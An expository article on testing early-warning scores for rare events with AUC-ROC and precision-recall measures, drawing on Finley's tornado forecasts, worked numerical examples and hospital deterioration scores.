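# Evaluating early-warning scores for rare events with AUC-ROC over successive test windows

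## How a warning score for rare events is tested

An early-warning score is a number that a forecaster gives to each of many cases before anyone knows the outcomes. A higher number means the forecaster thinks a rare event is more likely. The cases may be countries at risk of mass violence, firms that could default, patients whose kidneys could fail, or scientific papers that could become unusually influential. To test the score, someone collects outcomes from a period that was not used to build it and checks whether the events occurred mostly in cases with high scores. Counting how many forecasts were right is nearly worthless for rare events, as forecasters have known since a dispute over tornado forecasts in 1884.

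### Finley's tornadoes

From March to May of that year Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps declared, twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favorable or unfavorable to tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts all 2,803 forecasts into one table:

| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
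|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 occasions (28 with a tornado and 2,680 without), or 96.6% of the time. Two months after these results were published, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. That forecaster would have scored higher because accuracy counts every mistake the same, and he would have made only 51 mistakes, all missed tornadoes, while Finley made 95 (72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes).

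Finley's forecasts were still informative. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that Finley gave warning of 55% of the tornadoes and raised false alarms on only 2.6% of the occasions without one. Issuing the same 100 tornado forecasts at random would have caught about two tornadoes, whereas Finley caught 28. Accuracy can therefore rank never forecasting a tornado above an informative set of forecasts, though it does not always do so. In the monthly figures that Murphy reprints, Finley's 8-hour forecasts for May were 98.6% correct, compared with 97.5% for never forecasting a tornado. The other three groups of Finley's forecasts were less accurate than never forecasting one. When only about 2% of cases are events, never forecasting an event is about 98% accurate, and a few dozen false alarms are enough to make an informative forecast score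 lower.

### Cases, events and the four cells

A score gives more detail than Finley's yes-or-no forecasts. In the running example used here, a forecaster scores 1,000 units (districts, say, or firms) at the start of each year. At the end of the year, someone measures an outcome for every unit, such as the fall in its income. Units whose fall passes a cut-off count as events. In a typical year about 5% do, which makes 50 events and 950 non-events.

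The horizon is how long after the score an event can occur and still count, here twelve months. A test window is a period later than the data the forecaster used to build the score, here any one of the following years. The base rate is the share of cases that turn out to be events, here 5%. Class imbalance, meaning unequal numbers of events and non-events, is another way to describe the base rate, since a base rate of 5% always means 19 non-events for every event.

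The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project produces a real score of this kind. Each year it ranks more than 160 countries by their likelihood of a new episode of mass killing, according to the project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*. These events are even rarer, with one or two countries a year on average suffering a new mass killing, according to the project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2022–23* (2022).

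A score turns into warnings once someone picks a cut-off and raises an alarm for every case above it. Suppose the forecaster warns about the 100 units with the highest scores, and 30 of the year's 50 events are among them. Every unit then falls into one of four cells:

| | Event | Non-event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 hits | 70 false alarms | 100 |
| No alarm | 20 misses | 880 correct negatives | 900 |
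| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Machine-learning papers call the same cells true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The forecaster here is right about 910 units, or 91%, but would have been right about 95% by never issuing a warning, so Gilbert's objection applies again.

Testers therefore use other ratios. The true positive rate is the share of events that received an alarm, 30 out of 50 or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-events that received an alarm, 70 out of 950 or 7.4%. Each of these rates uses only one column of the table. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by an event, 30 out of 100 or 30%. It uses both columns, so it depends on the base rate as well as on the score.

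Weather forecasters use "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate and "false alarm ratio" for the share of alarms that no event followed, which is one minus precision. Finley's tornado forecasts had a false alarm rate of 2.6%. Their false alarm ratio was 72%, according to the worked example in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center. Anyone who confuses the two terms will think the forecasts much better or much worse than they were.

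### The event threshold and the alarm threshold

The four cells depend on two cut-offs, which people confuse because both turn a number into a yes or a no. The event threshold applies to the measured outcome and sets how far a unit's income must fall before the year counts as an event. The alarm threshold applies to the score and sets how high it must be before the forecaster issues a warning. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, call these the target threshold and the decision threshold, and point out that the base rate depends only on the outcomes.

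The museum's score has both an event threshold and an alarm threshold. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* defines an event as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians, targeted as members of a group, within 12 months. The alarm threshold is a rank: the project treats the top 30 countries as high risk. Extending that list to 40 would change which countries get attention, while lowering the minimum death toll to 500 would change which past years count as events, and therefore every figure that a tester computes from them.

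With the 1,000 units the difference looks like this:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 alarms, original event threshold | 30 | 70 | 20 | 880 | 5% |
| 200 alarms, original event threshold | 40 | 160 | 10 | 790 | 5% |
| 100 alarms, stricter event threshold | 12 | 88 | 8 | 892 | 2% |

Doubling the number of alarms catches ten more events but adds 90 false alarms, and the base rate stays the same. The stricter event threshold leaves the alarms unchanged but reclassifies 30 of the 50 events as non-events, so 18 hits become false alarms.

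When a warning score is itself a probability, 50% can be the wrong cut-off for an alarm. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) forecasts strong wind and heavy rain at weather stations in southeastern France. An event is a value above some level of wind or rain, and an alarm follows when the forecast probability of that event passes a separate cut-off. If the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies, the gap between true and false positive rates is largest when this second cut-off equals the base rate. For events with a base rate of 5%, a forecaster who wants the largest gap should warn at any probability above 5%.

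### The ROC curve and the area under it

The best alarm threshold depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost, and the tester often does not know. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, gets around this by running through every possible alarm threshold in turn. Six cases are enough to build one. Two of them are events, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four are non-events, with scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The tester starts with a threshold so high that nobody gets an alarm and lowers it one case at a time:

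| Alarm for scores of at least | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| (no alarms) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) gives a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each event moves the curve up by 1/2, and each non-event moves it right by 1/4. The area under the curve, called AUC-ROC or AUC, consists of a strip 1/4 wide and 1/2 high and a block 3/4 wide and 1 high, so it equals 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875.

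A second way to calculate the AUC shows more clearly what it means. Pairing each of the 2 events with each of the 4 non-events gives 8 pairs. The event with score 0.9 scores higher than all four non-events. The event with score 0.4 scores higher than three of them and lower than the one with 0.8. The event therefore has the higher score in 7 of the 8 pairs, and 7/8 is 0.875.

The two methods have to agree. Every step to the right belongs to one non-event, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of events with higher scores than that non-event. Adding up the strips averages this share over all the non-events, and the result is the share of all pairs in which the event comes out on top. AUC-ROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. For n₁ events with scores xᵢ and n₀ non-events with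 scores yⱼ,

AUC = (1 / n₁n₀) × Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where S is 1 if xᵢ is larger than yⱼ, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 if xᵢ is smaller.

In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this reading to radiologists with an example that has many ties. One reader had rated brain-scan images of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these patients, 51 had the disease and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs of one patient with the disease and one without. The diseased patient had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half gives 2,487 + 155 = 2,642, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an AUC of 0.893. Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines and measuring the area under them gives the same figure. Hanley and McNeil also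 showed that this is the quantity behind the Wilcoxon test, an older statistical test that uses only ranks. The AUC likewise depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 0.9 in the small example to 900 would leave it at 0.875.

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and scores that carry no information have an AUC of 0.5 on average. If "tornado" counts as a score of 1 and "no tornado" as a score of 0, Finley's forecasts have an AUC of 0.76. Never forecasting a tornado makes every pair a tie, which gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC therefore ranks Finley's forecasts above never forecasting a tornado, while accuracy wrongly ranked them below it. Within months of Finley's paper, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed a closely related measure, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.523 for Finley. For a yes-or-no forecast, the AUC is that difference plus one, divided by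 two.

### When the cases are moments in time

The 1,000 units form a cross-section of cases all scored on the same day. Other warning systems follow a single patient, machine or weather station over time, so each case is a moment. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) describes hospital systems of this kind as typically predicting at every time step whether the event will occur within a fixed horizon. Each event-versus-non-event pair then compares two moments instead of two units in the same year. If the score drifts upward over time for reasons unrelated to the event, that drift affects the AUC.

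The horizon also needs a careful definition, because it can mean a single future time or a whole window. Baggio and Muzy ask whether the wind will be above the threshold at one particular time, between one and six hours ahead. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, asks whether an event will begin at any point in the next 5, 10 or 20 trading days. The data cover 350 US stocks, followed daily from 2004 to 2011, and the event is the start of an episode in which a statistical test flags a stock's price as accelerating too fast for a random walk. A longer window can only add events, and the base rate in Singh's data ranges from 0.4% to 1.4% depending on the horizon. *HEPA* (2026), which presents a general model for predicting events in time series, handles the same variation by computing a separate AUC for each horizon and averaging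 them.

Singh drops days when an episode is already under way, because recognizing a crisis that has started should not count as predicting it. Singh also drops the last days of each series, because their horizon runs past the end of the data and it is unknown whether an event followed. There must also be a gap between the training data and the test window. Some of Singh's inputs summarize the previous 60 days and the label covers up to 20 days ahead, so neighboring rows share much of their information. Singh calculates that a gap of 87 trading days is enough to prevent the overlap and leaves 140.

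Events are easy to overcount because, with a 20-day horizon, one episode can produce up to 20 rows that count as events. *Measurement-Driven Early Warning for Resilient 5G NSA Railway Networks* (2025) samples a train's mobile connection every tenth of a second, producing many rows, but the recordings contain only 23 independent breakdowns, too few to set some aside for a final test. False alarms can be overcounted in the same way. *CG-MambaNet* (2026) reports that in seizure prediction, one brief disturbance in the recording can set off dozens of alarms in a row, which an implanted device would treat as one.

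Many testers also count by episode, where an episode is one real occurrence however many rows it fills. They report how many episodes got a warning, how early the warnings came, and how many separate false alarms the score raised. An AUC over rows does not show this, because a score could rank most pre-event days well by doing very well on a few long episodes while missing the short ones entirely. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) reports AUC alongside episode counts, on the grounds that row-level measures alone do not show whether a new outbreak got a timely warning.

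### What to hold constant

Fifty events in a typical year is a small number, and the count varies from year to year. In a recession, 120 of the 1,000 units might cross the event threshold, compared with only 15 in a calm year. The base rate varied even within Finley's three months, when a tornado followed 1.7% of the 8-hour forecasts in March, 1.5% in April and 2.5% in May. The months had only 13, 14 and 14 tornadoes, so correctly forecasting one more or one fewer would change a month's true positive rate by seven or eight percentage points. The 8-hour forecasts also covered different hours, with mornings and afternoons in March and April but only the period from 3 p.m. in May, and this alone could have raised the base rate.

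*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) observes that institutions routinely work under shifting risks. To compare one test window with the next, a tester has to decide whether to fix the event threshold or let it move with each year's outcomes. With a fixed threshold, an event means the same loss of income every year, but the number of events swings. A moving threshold, set for instance by z-score (distance from the mean in standard deviations), keeps the number of events steady because roughly the same share of units qualifies each year. However, a loss that counts as an event in a mild year may not count in a harsh one.

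Weather services use both kinds of definition. Pic and colleagues give the example of MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, which uses the same heat-warning thresholds throughout Switzerland, with daily mean temperatures above 25°C or 27°C for three days running, but takes into account how unusual rain is in a given place when issuing rain warnings. Forecasters face a similar choice when setting the alarm threshold. If they keep the same cut-off on the score, the number of alarms will vary from year to year, but if the budget allows exactly 100 alarms, the cut-off must change.

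## The case for AUC-ROC when events are rare

Suppose the forecaster's score separates events from non-events equally well every year, but 15 of the 1,000 units suffer an event in a calm year and 120 in a recession. To tell whether the score has improved or worsened, a tester needs a measure that doesn't change merely because events became more or less common. Defenders of AUC-ROC start from this requirement. In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) answer a critique of AUC in risk assessment by pointing out that AUC, unlike accuracy, has the same meaning and the same chance level on every dataset.

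In the running example, 60% of events and 7.4% of non-events received an alarm. If those two rates hold every year, the alarms turn out like this:

| | Events | Hits | False alarms | Precision | AUC of the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 15 | 9 | 73 | 11% | 0.76 |
| Typical year | 50 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0.76 |
| Recession | 120 | 72 | 65 | 53% | 0.76 |

Precision is nearly five times as high in the recession as in the calm year, but the forecaster is no better at distinguishing units that will have the event from those that won't. A tester who compared the years by precision would wrongly conclude that the score had improved, when the increase came from the economy.

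### Why the base rate drops out

Write G₁(t) for the share of events with scores above t, and G₀(t) for the share of non-events with scores above t. These are the true and false positive rates at the alarm threshold t, and the ROC curve consists of the points (G₀(t), G₁(t)) for every t. The base rate π appears in neither coordinate, since each rate uses cases from one class only, but it does appear in precision:

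precision = πG₁(t) / (πG₁(t) + (1 − π)G₀(t)).

The same holds for a finite set of cases. For each non-event, h is the share of events that score higher than it does, with ties counting half. The AUC is the average of h over all non-events. Replacing every non-event with ten copies doesn't change this average. Deleting non-events at random gives each the same chance of remaining, so the expected average over those that remain equals the average over the full set. The false positive rate at any fixed threshold is also an average over non-events, so the expected ROC curve doesn't change either. The same argument with the classes swapped applies to deleting or copying events, as long as at least one event remains.

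The six cases used earlier to build a ROC curve illustrate this. The events scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the non-events scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The non-events' values of h are 1/2, 1, 1 and 1, so the AUC is their average, 0.875. If the tester deletes one non-event at random, the AUC has a 1/4 chance of rising to 1, when the deleted case is the one at 0.8, and a 3/4 chance of falling to 0.833. The expected AUC is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.833 = 0.875, the same as before the deletion.

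Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, checked the result by simulation. They drew scores for non-events from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for events from one with the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, to represent a poor, a middling and a good classifier. Each dataset had 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were events, and they repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC was the same at all three base rates (in theory about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86 for the three classifiers). In a related simulation, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 when 10% of cases were events and 0.39 when 1% were.

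Although the expected AUC is constant, the measured AUC still varies by chance and is less certain when it is based on few events. One critique counted this uncertainty as a failure to handle class imbalance. In reply, Baker and colleagues accept that the confidence intervals widen but point out that a tester can calculate by how much.

### What has to stay the same

The proof assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same when the base rate changes. Random deletion guarantees this, but a real change in the base rate from one year to the next does not.

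Richardson and colleagues show the difference with a program that predicts which parts of an antibody will bind to its target. When they added or removed non-binding parts at random, the AUC stayed the same. When they instead added copies of the lowest-scoring non-binding part, the AUC rose, because the new non-events were easy to rank below the events. In the small example, adding four non-events with scores of 0.1 likewise raises the AUC from 0.875 to 0.9375. This rise comes from the easier non-events rather than the rarity of events, since four extra non-events with the same mix of scores as the original ones would have left the AUC at 0.875.

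Researchers already disagreed in 2005 about how often the assumption holds in practice. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on it where a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or where the measurements are causes of the class. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the concern applies mainly to problems where the measurements cause the class, rather than the class causing the measurements. A disease causes its symptoms, so an increase in the number of patients need not change the symptoms each patient has, and the AUC should stay the same. Early-warning scores often use causes instead. A drought that makes more farms fail also changes the rainfall readings, and therefore the scores, of farms that survive.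 For such a score, the invariance is a reason to look for an explanation other than the base rate when the AUC changes, but it does not guarantee that the AUC will stay the same.

### A chance level that does not move

The main alternative to AUC-ROC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. Testers usually compute it as average precision, by setting the alarm threshold at each event's score in turn and averaging the resulting precision values. In the six-case example, precision is 1 at the event with score 0.9 and 2/3 at the event with score 0.4, so the area is 0.83. With ten copies of every non-event, precision at the lower-scoring event drops to 2/12 and the area drops to 0.58, while the AUC-ROC stays at 0.875.

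The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves also have different chance levels. If scores are unrelated to outcomes, an event is as likely to rank above a non-event as below it, so the expected AUC-ROC is 0.5 whatever the base rate. Events follow random alarms as often as they follow any other cases, so precision equals the base rate at every threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve therefore also equals the base rate, apart from small-sample effects. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) likewise uses the base rate as the area for a score that gives every case the same value.

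For the 1,000 units, a score that ranks units at random would have a precision-recall area of about 0.015 in the calm year, 0.05 in a typical year and 0.12 in the recession. An area of 0.12 would be eight times the chance level in the calm year but no better than chance in the recession. Readers would need each year's base rate to interpret a chart of yearly precision-recall areas, whereas a single line at 0.5 marks chance for every year on a chart of AUCs.

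When events are common, even a worthless detector can have a high precision-recall area. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests methods for detecting that a learning agent's environment has changed. Most of the recorded moments come after the change, so a worthless detector would have a precision-recall area of about 0.67 on the raw data. The benchmark compares matched moments to bring this baseline close to 0.5, and still uses AUC-ROC as its main measure.

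Dividing by the base rate looks like an easy repair. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling the area so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. The results still changed with the base rate, by an amount that depended on the classifier. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analyzing model performance, offers a more elaborate correction that Flach and Kull proposed in 2015, which replaces precision and recall with "gains":

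precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision),

and likewise for recall. Substituting the formula for precision reduces the precision gain to 1 − G₀(t)/G₁(t), which is free of the base rate. It is 0.88 in all three years of the table. The recall gain is not free of it. At a true positive rate of 60% it is 0.99 in the calm year and 0.91 in the recession, so the area under the corrected curve can still drift.

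### The claim that precision-recall is better for rare events

Despite these properties, many machine-learning papers and textbooks recommend the precision-recall area whenever events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, examined that advice and concluded that it is wrong as a general rule. They start by writing both areas in terms of the false positive rate at the events' scores. If t is the score of a randomly chosen event and A(t) is the share of all cases that score above t, then

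AUC-ROC = 1 − E[G₀(t)],

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × E[G₀(t) / A(t)],

where E is the average over events. The first formula restates the pair-counting definition, since G₀(t) is the share of non-events that outrank the event. The second follows because (1 − π)G₀(t)/A(t) is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the areas differ only in the division by A(t). This is a small number near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count for more.

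McDermott and colleagues then ask how much each area rises when a forecaster corrects one mistake, meaning a non-event ranked immediately above an event. Swapping the two reorders only that pair, so AUC rises by 1/(n₁n₀) wherever the mistake was in the ranking. With 50 events and 950 non-events, that is 1/47,500, or about 0.00002. The gain in average precision depends on where the mistake was. If the swap moves an event from second place to first, precision at that event goes from 1/2 to 1, and average precision rises by 0.01. If it moves the 48th event from place 501 to place 500, average precision rises by about 0.000004, which is about 2,600 times less.

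McDermott and colleagues state in their theorem that correcting the higher of two mistakes always increases the precision-recall area more. This is slightly too strong for average precision as testers usually compute it. Suppose a ranking has, from top to bottom, four non-events, two events, one non-event and one event. Swapping the fourth non-event with the event just below it raises precision at that event from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Swapping the last non-event with the event just below it raises precision at that event from 3/8 to 3/7, a gain of 0.054. The gain equals the precision at the event before the swap divided by the event's new position, so the lower correction can bring the larger gain only where precision rises quickly further down the list. Correcting the higher mistake still generally brings the larger gain, because of its position in the ranking and not because events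 are rare. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the areas should depend on which mistakes matter to the user.

### Groups with more events

The extra weight that the precision-recall area gives to the top of the ranking favors fixing mistakes in groups with more events. Suppose events are common in one region and very rare in another, and the scores are calibrated probabilities. If the base rate in the second region is 1%, at most 2% of its cases can score 0.5 or more, so nearly all the mistakes near the top of the combined ranking will involve the first region. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the base rate in the group with fewer events approaches zero, the correction that raises the precision-recall area most will almost certainly be a swap between two members of the group with more events.

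They tested this on artificial data with two equally large groups, one with a base rate of 5% and the other 1%, and an initial AUC of about 0.85. In one experiment, with 200 cases per group, they made 50 corrections in a row, each time fixing the ranking mistake whose correction most improved the chosen metric. In another, with 100 cases per group, they made 25 rounds of small random reshuffles, moving no case more than three places, and kept the best of a handful of candidates each time. They repeated both experiments on 20 random datasets. When they chose the changes by AUC, ranking improved about equally within both groups. When they chose by the area under the precision-recall curve, ranking improved much more within the group with more events, and in the reshuffling experiment the AUC within the other group fell. At a base rate of 1%, groups this small contain only one or two events,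 so the experiments show the direction of the effect better than its size.

The real datasets covered income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care, each split once by sex and once by race. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on each and checked whether a higher overall AUC or precision-recall area went with a larger gap in AUC between the groups with more and fewer positive outcomes. The results were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates, but where the rates differed more, the precision-recall area was more closely tied to the gap than AUC was. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the ratio of base rates and the size of this effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002). None of these outcomes is rare, with base rates from 9% to 97%, and the largest ratio between groups was about 2.8, compared with 5 in the artificial data. The case for the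 effect with rare events therefore depends on the proof and the simulations.

Someone who chooses between versions of an early-warning score by the area under the precision-recall curve could pick one that ranks countries better within a violent region over one that is better at spotting the first signs of trouble elsewhere. A user who cares equally about every missed event would not want that.

### How the advice spread, and what came after

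McDermott and colleagues also used language models to filter more than 1.5 million papers and had people check the results. They found 424 that claim the precision-recall area is preferable because of class imbalance. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The most cited source, with 144 citations, was a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich argue that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative under imbalance. They do not say that the area under it is better for comparing models.

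*VAE-Inf* (2026), citing Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015), calls AUC-ROC potentially misleading under severe imbalance because the abundant non-events may dominate its value and a large improvement in identifying events may barely change it. With n₁ events, each event counts for 1/n₁ of the AUC however many non-events there are, but moving an event up a few places near the top of a long ranking does change the AUC very little. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUC-ROC potentially deceptive because a low false positive rate can hide a large number of false alarms. That is a fair objection to treating a high AUC as proof of a useful alarm, but it gives no reason to think that AUC changes with the base rate. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026)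 uses AUC because it is comparable between complications of different frequency, and adds average precision because AUC does not show how many of the top-ranked patients will develop the complication.

Other responses accept the mathematics but limit the advice drawn from it. Blopig's *Optimising for PR AUC vs ROC AUC*, a blog post on an early version of the paper, agrees that the precision-recall area is biased toward high-scoring mistakes but still recommends reporting it alongside AUC. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a competition to detect early neoplasia in the esophagus, cites McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither area is always preferable. McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend AUC when nobody yet knows how serious misses and false alarms will be, or when misses are the more serious error. They recommend the precision-recall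 area when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not at stake, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. Their advice to use AUC when misses are more serious is weaker than it sounds, because AUC avoids discounting low-ranked events but gives them no extra weight.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend AUC when a budget limits the number of alarms and the size of that budget is uncertain. If the user can decide about each case separately, they prefer measures that also test whether the probabilities are right, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 otherwise). But their analysis assumes a fixed base rate, and the Brier score changes when the base rate does. A forecaster who gave every unit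 that year's base rate as its probability would have a Brier score of 0.015 in the calm year and 0.106 in the recession, but an AUC of 0.5 in both, because the forecasts would not rank the units.

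## The case against relying on AUC-ROC for rare events

AUC-ROC stays the same when events become rarer, even though each true alarm then comes with more false ones. Its defenders value this property, but people who act on warnings often object to it. A nurse who answers a hospital's alarms sees only the patients who set one off, and much of the work goes into false alarms. Critics conclude that AUC is the wrong measure for deciding whether a warning system is worth running.

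### From two rates to precision

Among N cases with base rate π there are πN events, and a score with true positive rate TPR catches πN × TPR of them. It also raises false alarms on (1 − π)N × FPR of the non-events, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the hits by all the alarms cancels N and gives the earlier formula for precision. Dividing the hits by the false alarms instead separates the score from the base rate:

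hits per false alarm = (TPR / FPR) × (π / (1 − π)).

The ROC curve shows the first factor and leaves out the second. Suppose a score has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 on the 1,000 units:

| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 12.4 |

At the lower base rate, the user has 107 alarms to follow up instead of 135, but only 8 are real instead of 40.

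The formula also implies that at least half the alarms are real only if the false positive rate is no higher than TPR × π/(1 − π). Even a score that catches every event therefore needs a false positive rate below about 5.3% at a base rate of 5%, and below about 1% at a base rate of 1%. At the 1% base rate, most alarms are false along 99% of the horizontal axis of the ROC curve, and AUC averages over the whole axis.

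*Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) deals with this by measuring only the left-hand part of the area under the ROC curve, up to a false positive rate equal to the dataset's imbalance. The drawback is that the result depends on few non-events. With 990 non-events and a limit of 1%, only the ten or so highest-scoring non-events affect it.

### The objection from hospitals

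Hospital early-warning scores combine readings such as blood pressure and breathing rate to identify ward patients who may soon deteriorate. Researchers usually judge these scores by AUC-ROC, also called the C-statistic in medicine. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) accept that AUC-ROC does not depend on the base rate and think this is useful for most diagnostic tests. Leaving out the base rate makes sense when assessing a blood test, because the assessor does not know which patients doctors will use it on. Doctors also tend to order a test for patients who may well have the disease.

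Neither reason applies to a score that a hospital calculates for every ward patient. The hospital knows who will get a score, and it knows that deterioration is rare, at about two events per 100 patient-days. At that base rate, a score with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 67%. Raising the false positive rate to 4% cuts the precision to 34%, but moving the entire ROC curve three percentage points to the right would lower the AUC by only about 0.03.

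Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sample scores:

| | Red score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| True positive rate | 85% | 70% |
| Precision | 11% | 30% |
| Alarms per day for 100 patients | 16 | 6 |
| Patients checked per event found | 9 | 3 |

Red has the higher AUC, but its precision is at most 11% at any alarm threshold. With two events a day, Red finds 0.3 more events a day than Blue and raises ten more alarms, or about 33 extra alarms per extra event. (Blue's true positive rate and precision imply closer to five alarms a day than six, which would raise the ratio to about 36.) A hospital might accept that many extra alarms, but it could not calculate the number from the two AUCs.

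They recommend reporting the true positive rate at each plausible alarm threshold and at least one measure of workload. This can be the precision, the number of patients staff must check to find one event (one divided by the precision), or the number of alarms per day. They also warn against judging precision by the standards of ordinary diagnosis. A precision below 50% is usually unacceptable in a diagnostic test, but an early-warning alarm leads only to a brief check and may prevent a death.

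A hospital needs to know the score's precision on its own wards, but precision changes with the base rate, so precision alone cannot show whether the score has got worse. The paper's title also overstates its argument. The example shows that AUC is not enough to choose between Red and Blue, but AUC still measures how well each score ranks patients overall.

### Six scores on the same patients

A comparison on real patients shows how much this matters. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the northeastern United States. An event was a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward within 24 hours of a reading. Three of the scores (eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index) are commercial AI products, while NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS are simple public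 scores calculated by adding up points.

To compare precision fairly, they matched each score's alarm thresholds to those of NEWS. The moderate-risk threshold caught a share of events as close as possible to that caught by a NEWS of 5, and the high-risk threshold had nearly the same false positive rate as a NEWS of 7.

| Score | AUC | Precision at moderate-risk threshold | Precision at high-risk threshold |
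|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% |

eCART had the highest AUC and also the highest precision at both thresholds, so ranking the scores by AUC correctly identified the best one. (Two of the authors receive royalties from eCART's patent.) But about five in six of eCART's moderate-risk alarms were false, even though its AUC was almost 0.9. The published rates imply that an event followed only about 1.1% of readings.

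AUC was a poorer guide to the other five scores. NEWS and the Rothman Index have almost identical AUCs, but at thresholds that caught about 51% of events, NEWS raised an alarm on 6.0% of readings and the Rothman Index on 8.2%, over a third more. MEWS has by far the lowest AUC, yet at the high-risk threshold it caught 27.6% of events and the Epic index only 24.2%, with similar false positive rates (about 1.5% and 1.6%). The Epic index's AUC is higher because it performs better at thresholds that would produce many more alarms. The moderate-risk comparison is too favorable to MEWS, however, because MEWS takes only a few values and the closest available threshold caught just 43.7% of events.

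Precision also depends on whether the tester counts readings or admissions. In a count by admission, NEWS at its moderate-risk threshold raised an alarm for 115,301 patients, 12% of whom deteriorated at some point in their stay. The Rothman Index raised an alarm for 76,287 patients, 15% of whom deteriorated. The Rothman Index now has the higher precision, although it missed 2,250 more of the patients who deteriorated.

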